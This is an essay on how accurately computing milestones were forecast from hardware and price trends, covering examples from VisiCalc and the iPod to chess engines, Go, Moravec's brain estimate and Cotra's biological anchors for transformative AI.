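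VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, came out for the Apple II in 1979. It showed a grid of numbers and formulas, and when the user changed one number, it recalculated all the others that depended on it. Bell credits VisiCalc with establishing the Apple II in offices. The computer had already been on sale for two years, and its hardware was good enough to run a spreadsheet. The missing complement was the program, which somebody first had to think of. This threshold therefore didn't depend on a further fall in chip prices, and a forecaster could not have predicted VisiCalc from memory prices alone, even with perfect data.

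The workstation was much easier to anticipate. It was a powerful computer for one engineer or scientist, and around 1980 designers agreed that it required a megabyte of memory, a display of a million dots, a processor that executed a million instructions per second, a ten-megabyte disk and a network that carried ten megabits per second. Apollo sold one in 1981 for about $45,000, and Nelson and Bell estimated that the price of the same performance then fell by about 30% a year. At that rate, it would reach $10,000 in 4.2 years, or 1985. Carnegie-Mellon University had predicted in 1979 that such machines could cost around $10,000 by the mid-1980s, and Bell's price range for workstations in 1985 starts at $10,000. The university still chose a supplier that failed, which Bell blamed on the detailed specification because it had taken too little account of how the technology would change.

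### The limit that falling prices could not move

A processor finds each item in memory by its address, a binary number with a fixed number of bits. An n-bit address can distinguish 2^n locations, so a processor with 16-bit addresses can use at most 65,536 bytes and one with 20-bit addresses about a million, even if memory becomes cheap enough to buy more.

Each doubling of a computer's memory needs one more address bit. Bell (1998), in *A Retrospective on What We Have Learned From the PDP-11*, put the rate at one bit every 18 months, because memory chips held four times as much every three years and many customers spent the same amount on each new computer. DEC introduced the PDP-11, a minicomputer with 16-bit addresses, in 1970, and had to extend its addressing two years after announcing that more address space was one of its goals. Bell and Strecker (1975), in *Computer Structures*, called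 too few address bits the only design mistake that is difficult to recover from. Programs and their data are built around addresses of a particular size, so changing that size could make customers' existing software useless.

The IBM PC's processor had 20-bit addresses, which reach 1,024 KB. The system reserved 384 KB, leaving 640 KB for programs. Someone who bought a PC with 64 KB in 1981, and could afford twice as much memory every 18 months, would have reached the limit after 3.3 doublings, or about five years. Bell thought that IBM's choice of processor held the personal computer back by a decade while the industry waited for Intel to extend its addresses, though this is hard to verify. But it was possible to predict within a few years when users would reach the limit, because the number of address bits was fixed and memory grew steadily.

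### Buying the future early

Falling prices could show when a machine would become affordable but not what people would do with it. The Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) dealt with this by building the machine before it was affordable and having its own researchers use it every day. In the December 1972 memo *Why Alto*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked for 10 to 30 copies of a personal computer, the Alto, at about $10,500 each (Lampson, 1972). He wrote that if PARC's theories about cheap, powerful personal computers were right, the Alto should demonstrate them convincingly, and "if they are wrong, we can find out why".

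Lampson (1988) wrote in *Personal Distributed Computing* that the PARC group predicted how hardware would develop and began working with a new kind of system five to ten years before it could become a commercial product. An Alto sold in 1974 would have cost $40,000 and found few buyers. In 1984 a personal computer with four times the memory and disk storage, but half the display, cost about $3,500. That is a price drop of nearly 22% a year, close to Bell's 20%. PARC's researchers spent that decade learning what such a machine could be used for.

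By October 1976 the Alto had a text editor that showed documents on the screen, drawing programs, high-quality printing, and shared files and electronic mail over a local network. The group also learned that each user needs a whole computer when it has to draw a full page of text and pictures in the fraction of a second a person takes to scan it, because the computer is then slower than the person. Most people in the mid-1970s assumed that computers were fast and people slow, so many users should share one machine. Lampson points out that this holds only while the computer presents information slowly and clumsily. In the original design, the screen image could take up half of the Alto's memory. Xerox built about 2,000 Altos, and Lampson describes them as the prototype for the workstations of the mid-1980s and the personal computers with windows of the late 1980s.

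Lampson says that PARC's researchers "simply overlooked" the spreadsheet, probably because a research laboratory had little use for one apart from the annual budget and purchase orders. Accountants might have asked for one early on, but PARC gave its early machines mostly to computer scientists, and the method finds only the uses that matter to the people who get the machines. It can also show that a use is still out of reach. Ten years of applying AI to office work at PARC produced nothing useful enough to justify its size and slowness.

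### Bell's forecasts of 2008

Bell ended his 2008 article by predicting several new classes of computer. He expected small devices descended from the mobile phone to become the world's main personal computer around 2010, absorbing the camera, music player, map, web browser and wallet. Phones did take on this role, but somewhat later than he predicted, as smartphones made up only about a fifth of phone sales in 2010. Since the mid-2010s manufacturers have sold more than a billion smartphones a year, several times the number of PCs, and for much of the world's population the phone is the only computer they own. Bell also expected people to connect the phone to a television for work that needs a large screen, but most bought laptops instead. His forecast deserves less credit than it would have a few years earlier, because the iPhone had already gone on sale in June 2007.

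The One Laptop per Child project aimed to make a $100 laptop for schoolchildren in poor countries. Its first model cost $188 in November 2007, about half the price of the cheapest PCs, and Bell called it "possibly disruptive". If the price had fallen 20% a year, it would have reached $100 in under three years, but it never did, and the project distributed only a few million machines. Screens, batteries and cases do not get cheaper as fast as chips do. Bell was more accurate when he described the project as the start of a cheaper sub-class that kept its data on the internet, because Google's partners began selling laptops of that kind, Chromebooks, in 2011.

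He thought a single cluster at the top of the price range would probably contain more than a million processors in 2010. The Sequoia supercomputer passed a million processor cores in 2012.

Bell's boldest forecast was for tens of billions of wireless sensors the size of dust, and eventually a trillion, embedded in almost everything. The world now has roughly twenty billion connected devices of all sizes, from electricity meters to doorbells, but hardly any are as small as dust. University laboratories have built working computers less than a millimetre across but have not found a mass market for them. Bell also included radio tags in this class, and manufacturers now sell tens of billions of those a year, mostly to identify clothes and parcels. The tags contain very small chips, but most have no sensors. Bell had written that wireless sensors would need new applications to become a true class,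 but so far larger devices have done most of the jobs people will pay for.

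## Uses that waited for several technologies at once, 1975 to 2010

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997), Gordon Bell and the database researcher Jim Gray, both then at Microsoft, forecast the next fifty years of computing and reviewed Bell's earlier forecasts. In 1975 Bell had predicted that a time-shared computer with eight megabytes of memory, then priced at $1 million, would sell for $8,000 in 1997, and that a single-user machine with 64 kilobytes, such as a pocket organizer, would sell for $100. Bell and Gray report that both predictions were accurate.

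The first forecast matches Bell's usual decline of 20% a year, which takes $1 million to about $7,400 in 22 years. But he did not foresee that mass production would push prices down further and let manufacturers sell 100 million personal computers a year. (Sales were nearer 80 million in 1997 and passed 100 million around 1999.) By 1997 a home computer costing about $2,000 usually had more than eight megabytes of memory, so the forecast was accurate for departmental machines but not for the home computers most people bought.

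Bell made the opposite mistake with software, where he was too optimistic. In 1960, after a year of research on speech recognition, he decided it was a 20-year problem and left to build computers instead. In a 1999 essay, published in Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine*, he wrote that it had been a 40-year problem and that he was usually "optimistic by a factor of two".

Price forecasts like Bell's follow one trend, but portable digital music, online video and dictation each had to wait for several technologies, some from other industries.

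### A thousand songs in a pocket

A compact disc uses about 1.4 million bits for each second of stereo sound, so a four-minute song takes up 42 megabytes. In the early 1980s Dieter Seitzer, a professor in Erlangen, Germany, wanted people to be able to order music from a central server over ISDN, a digital telephone service. This required shrinking the data nearly twelvefold, to 128,000 bits per second (Internet History Podcast, *On the 20th Birthday of the MP3*, 2015). According to the Internet Hall of Fame, Seitzer suggested the problem to a doctoral student, Karlheinz Brandenburg, although it seemed to have no practical use.

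The result was MP3, which saves space by discarding detail that listeners can't hear. It reduces the storage a song needs by a factor of 11, or about three and a half doublings. The price of disk space halved every year in the 1990s, so MP3 brought the crossing date forward by about three and a half years.

Processors also had to get faster. Before 1987, compressing music took hours even on a high-performance computer, according to *The mp3 History*, a timeline from Fraunhofer IIS, the institute that developed the format. That year its team did it in real time using several signal processors at once, and by 1994 a single chip could play the files. The institute's first prototype portable player held about one minute of music. A thousand four-minute songs would have needed 4,000 times as much storage.

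The first commercial players, in 1998, stored songs in flash memory. In 2000 the HanGo player used a five-gigabyte laptop disk, which held up to 80 hours of music, enough for a whole collection. But Aamoth (2014), in *Watch Steve Jobs Unveil the iPod 13 Years Ago*, recalls that players small enough for a pocket held only a few dozen songs, while those that held hundreds were comically large. Jon Rubinstein, who ran hardware engineering at Apple, said the large ones also took ten hours to fill.

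Storage was the main bottleneck for the iPod, Rubinstein recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jon Rubinstein* (2019). He asked the IBM group developing a miniature disk whether it could supply five gigabytes at the price he needed, and they laughed. In February 2001, at the end of a meeting in Japan, Toshiba engineers showed him a 1.8-inch disk of that capacity, which they weren't sure how to use because it held too little for a PC. Rubinstein found a suitable display and battery among parts that suppliers had recently begun making for mobile phones. Most Macs already had a fast connection, FireWire, that could load 1,000 songs in under ten minutes, according to Apple (2001). The iPod went on sale for $399 in November, nine months after the Toshiba meeting.

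OUPblog's *Apple announces iPod* recounts that some analysts doubted the iPod would sell, because of its price and Apple's lack of experience in consumer electronics. Early sales seemed to support them, since Apple shipped its millionth iPod only in June 2003, according to its *iTunes Music Store Hits Five Million Downloads* (2003). By then Apple had cut the price of the five-gigabyte model to $299 and made iPods for Windows users (Apple, 2002). It had also opened a legal online store with 200,000 songs, which sold five million downloads in eight weeks. Apple sold 4.4 million iPods in its 2004 financial year and 22.5 million in 2005.

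The small disk was the last part the function needed, but it is harder to say which part set off the jump in use. Owners could already copy their own CDs, so the store was not strictly necessary, and its effect is hard to separate from those of the lower price, Windows support and a new model released the same month.

### Video in a browser

The ISDN lines that Seitzer had in mind never reached most homes. Irwin Dorros, an AT&T executive, had expected the service to be everywhere by 1985, but people had little use for it then. Bell wrote in his 1999 essay that by the time they had computers to connect, ISDN was 10 to 20 times too slow for video.

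Bell and Gray had identified the connection to the home as the bottleneck. A telephone channel carried at most 64,000 bits per second, while digital television was expected to need five million, about 80 times as much. The time needed to close that gap depended on the growth rate assumed. Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, reported that the total bandwidth deployed was growing even faster than a forecast that it would triple every year. Tripling every year would close an 80-fold gap in four years. Bell put the growth of telephone capacity at about 15% a year, which would take 31 years.

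The actual date fell in between. Telephone and cable companies found ways to send much more data over wires they had already installed, one of the solutions Bell and Gray had thought possible. Viewers also accepted a much worse picture than television's. The first YouTube videos were small and blurry and needed roughly 300,000 bits per second, about a sixteenth of the television figure.

A browser also had to be able to play the video. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Jawed Karim, a programmer, looked for videos that witnesses had recorded. He had to download each file, and his computer might not have the software to play it. He later noticed an advertisement that played video using Flash, a browser add-on best known for animation. "I didn't even know that Flash could play videos," he recalls in Sequoia Capital's *YouTube ft. Steve Chen*. Flash had supported video since 2002,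 and most computers already had it installed. With Steve Chen and Chad Hurley, Karim built YouTube, which converted every upload to Flash. *YouTube rises above video competitors* (2006) quotes a market analyst who gave this conversion as a reason for the site's success.

Broadband was the last of the needed technologies to reach most households, and it was still spreading in 2005. Chen says it was unclear whether the internet could carry video at all. But for people who already had a fast connection, everything needed had been in place for about three years.

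The founders did not foresee the main use either. They launched YouTube as a dating site with the slogan "Tune In, Hook Up", according to MPR News' *YouTube turns 20 years old today* (2025). After a week with no uploads, they opened it to videos of any kind, but whole days still passed without a visitor. YouTube grew when people began putting its videos on their pages at MySpace, a social network. By mid-December 2005, YouTube had 8 million views a day, according to Sound & Vision's *Flashback 2005*. Entrepreneur's *Watching YouTube* puts the figure at more than 100 million a day by October 2006, when Google bought the company for $1.65 billion.

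In 1996 Bell bet Gray that another use of the same technology, the videophone, would be widespread by 2001. By the time he wrote his essay, he expected to lose. Video calls became routine for most office workers only in 2020, when the pandemic kept them at home.

### Typing by voice

In April 1997 the company Dragon surprised speech researchers by releasing the first commercial dictation program that could transcribe continuous speech, and IBM released a competitor in June. Later that year the speech researcher Roger Moore asked people at a leading conference in the field to estimate when twelve possible events would happen (*Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, Moore, 2005). The organisers found the answers so discouraging that they kept them out of the open literature, because they feared the effect on funding agencies.

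Moore and his colleagues repeated the survey every six years. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the median answers, some of them to statements that the organisers added later:

| Survey | Most new PCs have dictation | Recognition equals an average human transcriber | Phones translate between two speakers | Most text is created by speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
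| 1997 | 2000 | 2020 | not asked | not asked |
| 2003 | 2010 | 2030 | 2030 | 2100 |
| 2009 | 2015 | 2035 | 2040 | never |
| 2015 | 2016 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
| 2021 | 2020 | 2030 | 2034 | 2050 |

Between 1997 and 2009, most of these dates moved later by about 12 years or more. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years" and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

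Dictation saves time only if speaking and correcting the mistakes take less time than typing. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 150 seconds for 100 words. Speaking them at 120 words a minute takes 50 seconds, which leaves 100 seconds for corrections. Gray reported in 1999 that programs got about 95% of words right, given a good microphone and a speaker who had trained the system. With five errors in 100 words, dictation is faster only if the user can find and fix each one in less than 20 seconds on average. Someone who types 120 words a minute has no time left for corrections. Gray also reported that the error rate was falling by about 10% a year. At that pace, it takes about 15 years to get from 5% to 1%.

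The last requirement to be met was accurate speech recognition for any speaker in an ordinary room. Researchers achieved this in the 2010s by replacing the older statistical models with neural networks, which had also transformed image recognition in 2012. Few of them had expected this. In 2003, 41% of those surveyed thought the field would never abandon hidden Markov models, then the standard way to represent the sounds of speech, but in 2021 nobody did. Smartphones also helped, because typing on a small screen is slow and dictation can more easily improve on it.

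Accurate dictation did not replace typing. At the 1997 meeting, even people who were sure that PCs would come with dictation wondered how many owners would choose to use it. Moore, Li and Liao (2016), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, surveyed the general public and found that most users still preferred typing, partly for privacy. In 2026 every major phone and computer system includes dictation that needs no training, but people still type most of what they write.

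### Five reasons the dates surprise people

A use that needs several technologies becomes possible only when the last of them arrives. Suppose it needs three, and each is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, independently of the others. Each has an even chance of arriving within five years, but the chance that all three will have arrived by then is only one in eight. That chance doesn't reach one half until almost eight years have passed. A forecaster can therefore be right about every part and still expect the use too soon. This is particularly likely for someone who follows the fastest trend, as anyone who judged online video by total bandwidth did.

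Better algorithms reduce the computing power a use requires, so forecasts based on hardware gains alone give dates that are too late. Bell and Gray used the example of *Toy Story*, in which each film-quality frame had taken seven hours to compute on one processor. Computing the film in real time, at 24 frames per second, would need a processor 605,000 times faster, which they expected in about 2030. If algorithms improved as fast as hardware, the wait would halve, and they put the date at 2010. MP3 and the neural networks for speech were larger steps, which are harder to forecast.

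Mass production can push prices below the trend, as it did with the personal computer. The parts may also be mass-produced for another industry. For example, someone forecasting music players in 1998 would have had to follow mobile phones to know when small displays and batteries would become available.

People often find a use for a technology after it has been built. Toshiba's engineers built the iPod's disk without knowing what it would be used for, and YouTube's founders learned what people wanted from a video site by running one. In his essay, Bell warned against judging a market by one's own habits. He gave the example of Ken Olsen, his former boss at DEC, who predicted in 1977 that there would be no market for home computers. By then, Bell had spent about ten years studying how colleagues at DEC used computers at home.

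A use can also be possible for years before anyone combines the technologies it needs. Flash could play video three years before YouTube launched, and as with VisiCalc, nobody could have predicted the launch date from trends in price or speed.

Some of these errors make a forecast too early and others make it too late, so a forecaster can't correct for them all by shifting every date the same way.

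### How the 1997 forecasts turned out

Bell and Gray took several of their dates from other people. They wrote that "everyone foresees" a useful speech typewriter by the end of the century and that many predicted speech translation by 2010. Their figure for memory chips came from an industry roadmap. They themselves forecast that speech would be everywhere.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
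| A useful speech typewriter | 2000 | On sale from 1997, but widely useful only in the 2010s |
| A CD that holds 20 gigabytes | 2000 | CDs held 0.7 and single-layer DVDs 4.7; 23-gigabyte discs went on sale in Japan in 2003 |
| Translation from speech in one language to speech or text in another | 2010 | Met for simple sentences by a phone app in 2009; live translation of phone calls became a standard feature on some phones in 2024 |
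| Speech input and output in every system that has electronics | 2010 | Missed; common in phones, cars and home speakers by about 2020, but still absent from most appliances |
| A memory chip that holds 8 gigabytes | 2010 | The largest held half a gigabyte in 2010 and 4 gigabytes in 2023 |

The memory forecast failed because the trend slowed. The roadmap's figure was for working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The largest chips of this kind went from 64 megabits in 1996 to 4 gigabits in 2010, doubling every 28 months instead of every 18. Flash memory, which keeps its contents, did reach 8 gigabytes on one chip in 2010.

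Whether the translation forecast succeeded depends on the test. Jibbigo, an app released in 2009, translated travellers' sentences between English and Spanish, which met the literal wording of Bell and Gray's forecast. In January 2024 Samsung began selling phones that translate both sides of a call as people speak, and in 2025 Apple and Google brought live translation to earphones and more phones. By 2026 it is an everyday feature of phones and video meetings, usually with a delay of a few seconds, though courts and hospitals still use human interpreters when a mistake would be serious. The speech researchers surveyed in 2021 had expected translating telephones in 2034 and translation as good as a human interpreter's in 2036. Only 21 people answered, but their date for the telephones was about ten years too late, after decades in which researchers in their field had mostly promised too much.

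Bell's essay also advises forecasters to extrapolate from history where there is any, while expecting an occasional upset, such as when semiconductor chips replaced magnetic-core memory in the 1970s. It also advises them to bet against optimists in the short term. Bell added that engineers tend to be too cautious, because they can't see past the next two product generations, or about six years. He made this mistake himself in 1972, when he predicted that chips would improve for six more years and then level off.

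Doubling each wait in the 1997 forecasts tests his remark about being optimistic by a factor of two. It moves 2000 to 2003 and 2010 to 2023. The new dates are right for the 20-gigabyte disc and within a year for Samsung's translated calls, but still too early for the speech typewriter, speech in every device and the 8-gigabyte memory chip.

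## Predicting machine intelligence from hardware, 1957 to 2020

Gordon Bell used falling memory prices to forecast when people could afford a computer. Other researchers used trends in computing speed to forecast when a machine would match people at chess, and eventually at everything else. The arithmetic is the same, but forecasting machine intelligence also requires an estimate of how much computing power a mental task takes, which is much harder to measure than the size of a video file.

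### Chess

In a November 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Their evidence, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), was that one computer designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, one composed music and several were programmed with the rudiments of chess. Simon also expected machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future" (Open Philanthropy, 2016).

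Simon and Newell had no estimate of what champion-level chess requires. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) puts the best chess program of 1956 at a rating of 800 and that of 1997 at over 2700. He attributes most of the improvement to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. That is about 23 doublings, or one every 21 months. For the same increase to happen within the ten years Simon and Newell predicted, speed would have had to double every five months.

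The computer that eventually beat the champion Garry Kasparov did not model human thought, although *ComputerChess History*, written before that win, attributes the failed forecast to the difficulty of doing so. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains that early programs tried to imitate how people think about chess, and that Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, first showed that raw speed might work better.

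Once programmers relied on speed, they could measure what it was worth. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made his chess machine, Belle, play 20-game matches against itself, with one side looking a half-move (a turn by one player) further ahead. The version that looked three half-moves ahead scored only 4 points out of 20 against the version that looked four ahead. Under the usual rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent scores on average

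1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A score of 16 out of 20 therefore corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. Thompson's rule was 250 points per half-move. Each half-move multiplies the work by about 5.5, or two and a half doublings, so a doubling of speed was worth about 100 points. The gain shrank at ratings above 2000. A 2013 experiment with a much stronger program, Houdini 3, found the same pattern: a doubling added 303 points at the slowest setting and 79 at the fastest.

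In the early 1980s Thompson roughly calculated that a chess machine looking 12 or 13 half-moves ahead could compete for the world title. Belle looked eight ahead. Searching the extra four or five would require 10 to 12 doublings of computing speed, or 15 to 18 years at 18 months per doubling. Counting from 1982, that gives a date between 1997 and 2000.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly in a book published in 1990. He later said he had calculated the year 1998 from how far ahead a champion-level program must look and how fast special-purpose machines were improving. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his forecast as "by 2000". Both dates were close. Unlike Simon and Newell, Kurzweil had a measured requirement and a trend to project, and he was much nearer the event. In 1988 a machine called Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions per second, had already beaten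 a grandmaster in a tournament.

Its successor, Deep Blue, examined 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Search speed had doubled about eight more times in nine years. Deep Blue looked an average of 14 half-moves ahead, slightly beyond Thompson's figure. In May 1997 it beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes the progress up to that match as fairly regular, and Moravec's ratings imply a gain of about 46 points a year. According to *Chess and Informatics*, programs beat club players in the 1960s, first won a game against a master in 1978 and earned a master's rating in 1981. Most people remember only 1997, and the rating formula shows why the champion's defeat seems so sudden. The last column below ignores draws to keep the arithmetic simple.

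| Computer's rating compared with the champion's | Average score per game | Chance of winning a six-game match |
|---|---|---|
| 400 points lower | 9% | 0.1% |
| 200 points lower | 24% | 3% |
| Equal | 50% | 34% |
| 200 points higher | 76% | 85% |
| 400 points higher | 91% | 99% |

A chess computer that gains 46 rating points a year goes from 200 points below the champion to 200 above in less than nine years. For the first three decades of computer chess, a match against the champion would have shown almost nothing about how fast programs were improving.

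### Moravec's estimate for the whole brain

Moravec wanted to know how much computing power a machine would need to do everything a person can do. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had written robot vision software that does a similar job.

The retina processes about ten images per second and detects edges or motion at about a million points in each. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 100 million instructions per image and a billion per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. This matches the lower of Bostrom's two estimates.

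Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons instead of volume yields only 1 million MIPS. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate, based on a neuron count, that was a tenth of the later one.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so a thousandth might have sounded just as plausible.

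In 1998 a typical AI program had about 500 MIPS available. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers would get there around 2016 if their power doubled every year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or around 2024 if it doubled every 18 months. Moravec expected home computers to have that much power before 2030.

That was a good forecast of speed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card released in October 2022, performs about 8 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations per second, and several times more at the lower precision that neural networks use. But its memory falls far short of the brain's capacity, which Moravec put at 100 million megabytes, about 4,000 times what the card holds.

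When it arrived, a card like this could transcribe speech, translate, draw pictures from a description and run a small language model that held a conversation. It could not do a person's whole job, and nobody sold a robot that could use it to do ordinary housework unaided. It was also too slow to train a leading model. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which would take about 32 years at 10^14 FLOP per second. Moravec had foreseen this problem and expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful, then copy the results into each machine. A computer of that speed could have trained GPT-3 in 12 days.

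Moravec was less successful at predicting the order in which computers would gain abilities. He pictured human abilities as a landscape gradually flooded by rising computing power, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computers learned to hold a conversation long before they could handle objects as well as people do, probably because the internet supplied vast amounts of text but very little data on skilled hand movements.

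### Image recognition and Go

Moravec blamed AI's slow early progress on hardware. He wrote that the power available to most AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because research groups bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. But researchers also needed data and better methods.

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, entered the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had five guesses to identify the object in each photograph from 1,000 categories. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At that pace, programs would have matched AlexNet's result in about 2015.

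AlexNet trained for five or six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each and had been on sale since late 2010. The network's basic design dated from the 1980s. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* points out that many successful methods of this kind were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute. But AlexNet also needed data. It learned its 60 million parameters from 1.2 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection that researchers first released in 2009 after paying online workers to label the pictures.

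Forecasters overestimated how long computers would take to master Go. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat the best human players. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 to 1.

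Thompson's method would also have suggested a long wait for Go. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, and a Go position about 250. A good search can skip most of them, so at best, looking one half-move further ahead multiplies the work by about the square root of the number of legal moves. That is 6 for chess, close to Belle's 5.5, but 16 for Go, so each half-move requires four doublings of computing power instead of two and a half. Go programs also had no quick way to judge who was ahead, whereas chess programs can count pieces.

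DeepMind trained one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win, using human games and games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against the European champion than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. A version running on one machine with eight graphics cards won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A forecaster who counted only search speed would have missed the contribution of the trained networks, though training them still took far more computing power than researchers had in 1997.

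### Trading software for hardware

AI Impacts' *Research topic* suggests a model in which hardware and software can substitute for each other. A poor program on a fast computer may perform as well as a good program on a slow one, and the combinations that perform equally well form a curve.

*Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that Stockfish, a modern chess program, could play as well as Deep Blue while running on a 486-DX4, a home processor from 1994. That processor executes at most about 100 MIPS, while Moravec put Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, at least 30,000 times as much. Part of the gap exists because Deep Blue used its speed inefficiently, and the estimated gain over older chess software in general is about a hundredfold. The result still undermines Moravec's check. A machine can apparently play at Kasparov's level with a millionth of the power he estimated for the brain, so his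 figure of a thirtieth reflects the program Deep Blue ran and not how much power chess at that level requires.

In 1994, home computers were fast enough to beat the world chess champion, but nobody had written the program to do it. Forecasters call this a "hardware overhang". As with VisiCalc, a hardware trend can't show when somebody will write the program.

If hardware and software both improve steadily, their growth rates add. Researchers found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Combined with hardware that doubles every 18 months, this has the same effect as hardware alone doubling every eight and a half months.

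The substitution has limits. Neural-network chess programs lose more strength on slow computers than older types of program do. AI Impacts also warns that performance may depend on details that neither scale captures, such as the available training data. The ImageNet dataset was one such detail.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, considered hardware, software and spending together in a draft report on "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a mind with 2020 methods, rather than to run one as Moravec had, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute.

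She used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI lists them:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
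| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network; feedback takes up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network; feedback takes up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change improved the model. Predicting the next word gives immediate feedback, while a business plan may take years to succeed or fail, so learning from one takes far more compute.

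Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed to train transformative AI every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, mainly because she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative, and that such AI might need only short-horizon training.

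By 2026, even 2040 seemed too late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year, and they improved about threefold. Compute adjusted for better algorithms therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold as she expected. She had based her estimate for algorithms mainly on the study of how much compute a network needed to match AlexNet, and had said that she had researched this part of her forecast least. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while algorithms for the most advanced models were improving much faster.

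The medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^11 times GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 21 years, by 2041, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 11, by 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected growth to slow. The anchor is about 38 doublings away, so a mistake about the growth rate can matter more than a tenfold mistake about the requirement. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values for such rates instead of a range.

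Cotra's expectations have changed too. In February 2026, she expected AI to outperform the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of that year.

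Some critics think the requirement itself was the mistake. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected from the start that the anchors have little to do with how people will build such a system, and that new methods would change the requirement. David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, made a more specific criticism, reported in the blog's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argues that those comparisons would have given much the same figure in 2000 or 2040, however much the algorithms had changed.

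Defenders reply that the anchors only need to bound the computation required. Epoch AI describes training one enormous model as a "soft upper bound", because if brute force would work by a certain date, a cleverer method may work sooner. Even the evolution anchor may be too low to serve as an upper bound, though, because it counts the computation inside nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* discusses the additional computation needed to simulate the environment in which the creatures evolve.

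An upper bound on the computing power needed for transformative AI can support a claim that it will probably arrive by some date if the trends continue, but not a claim that it won't arrive earlier. Cotra's estimate of an 8% chance of arrival before 2030 needed support for the second kind of claim. An upper bound can also be very loose. Deep Blue proved that 3 million MIPS was enough to beat the world chess champion, but 100 MIPS would probably have been enough.

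## How often technology jumps off its trend: the studies of 2013 to 2022

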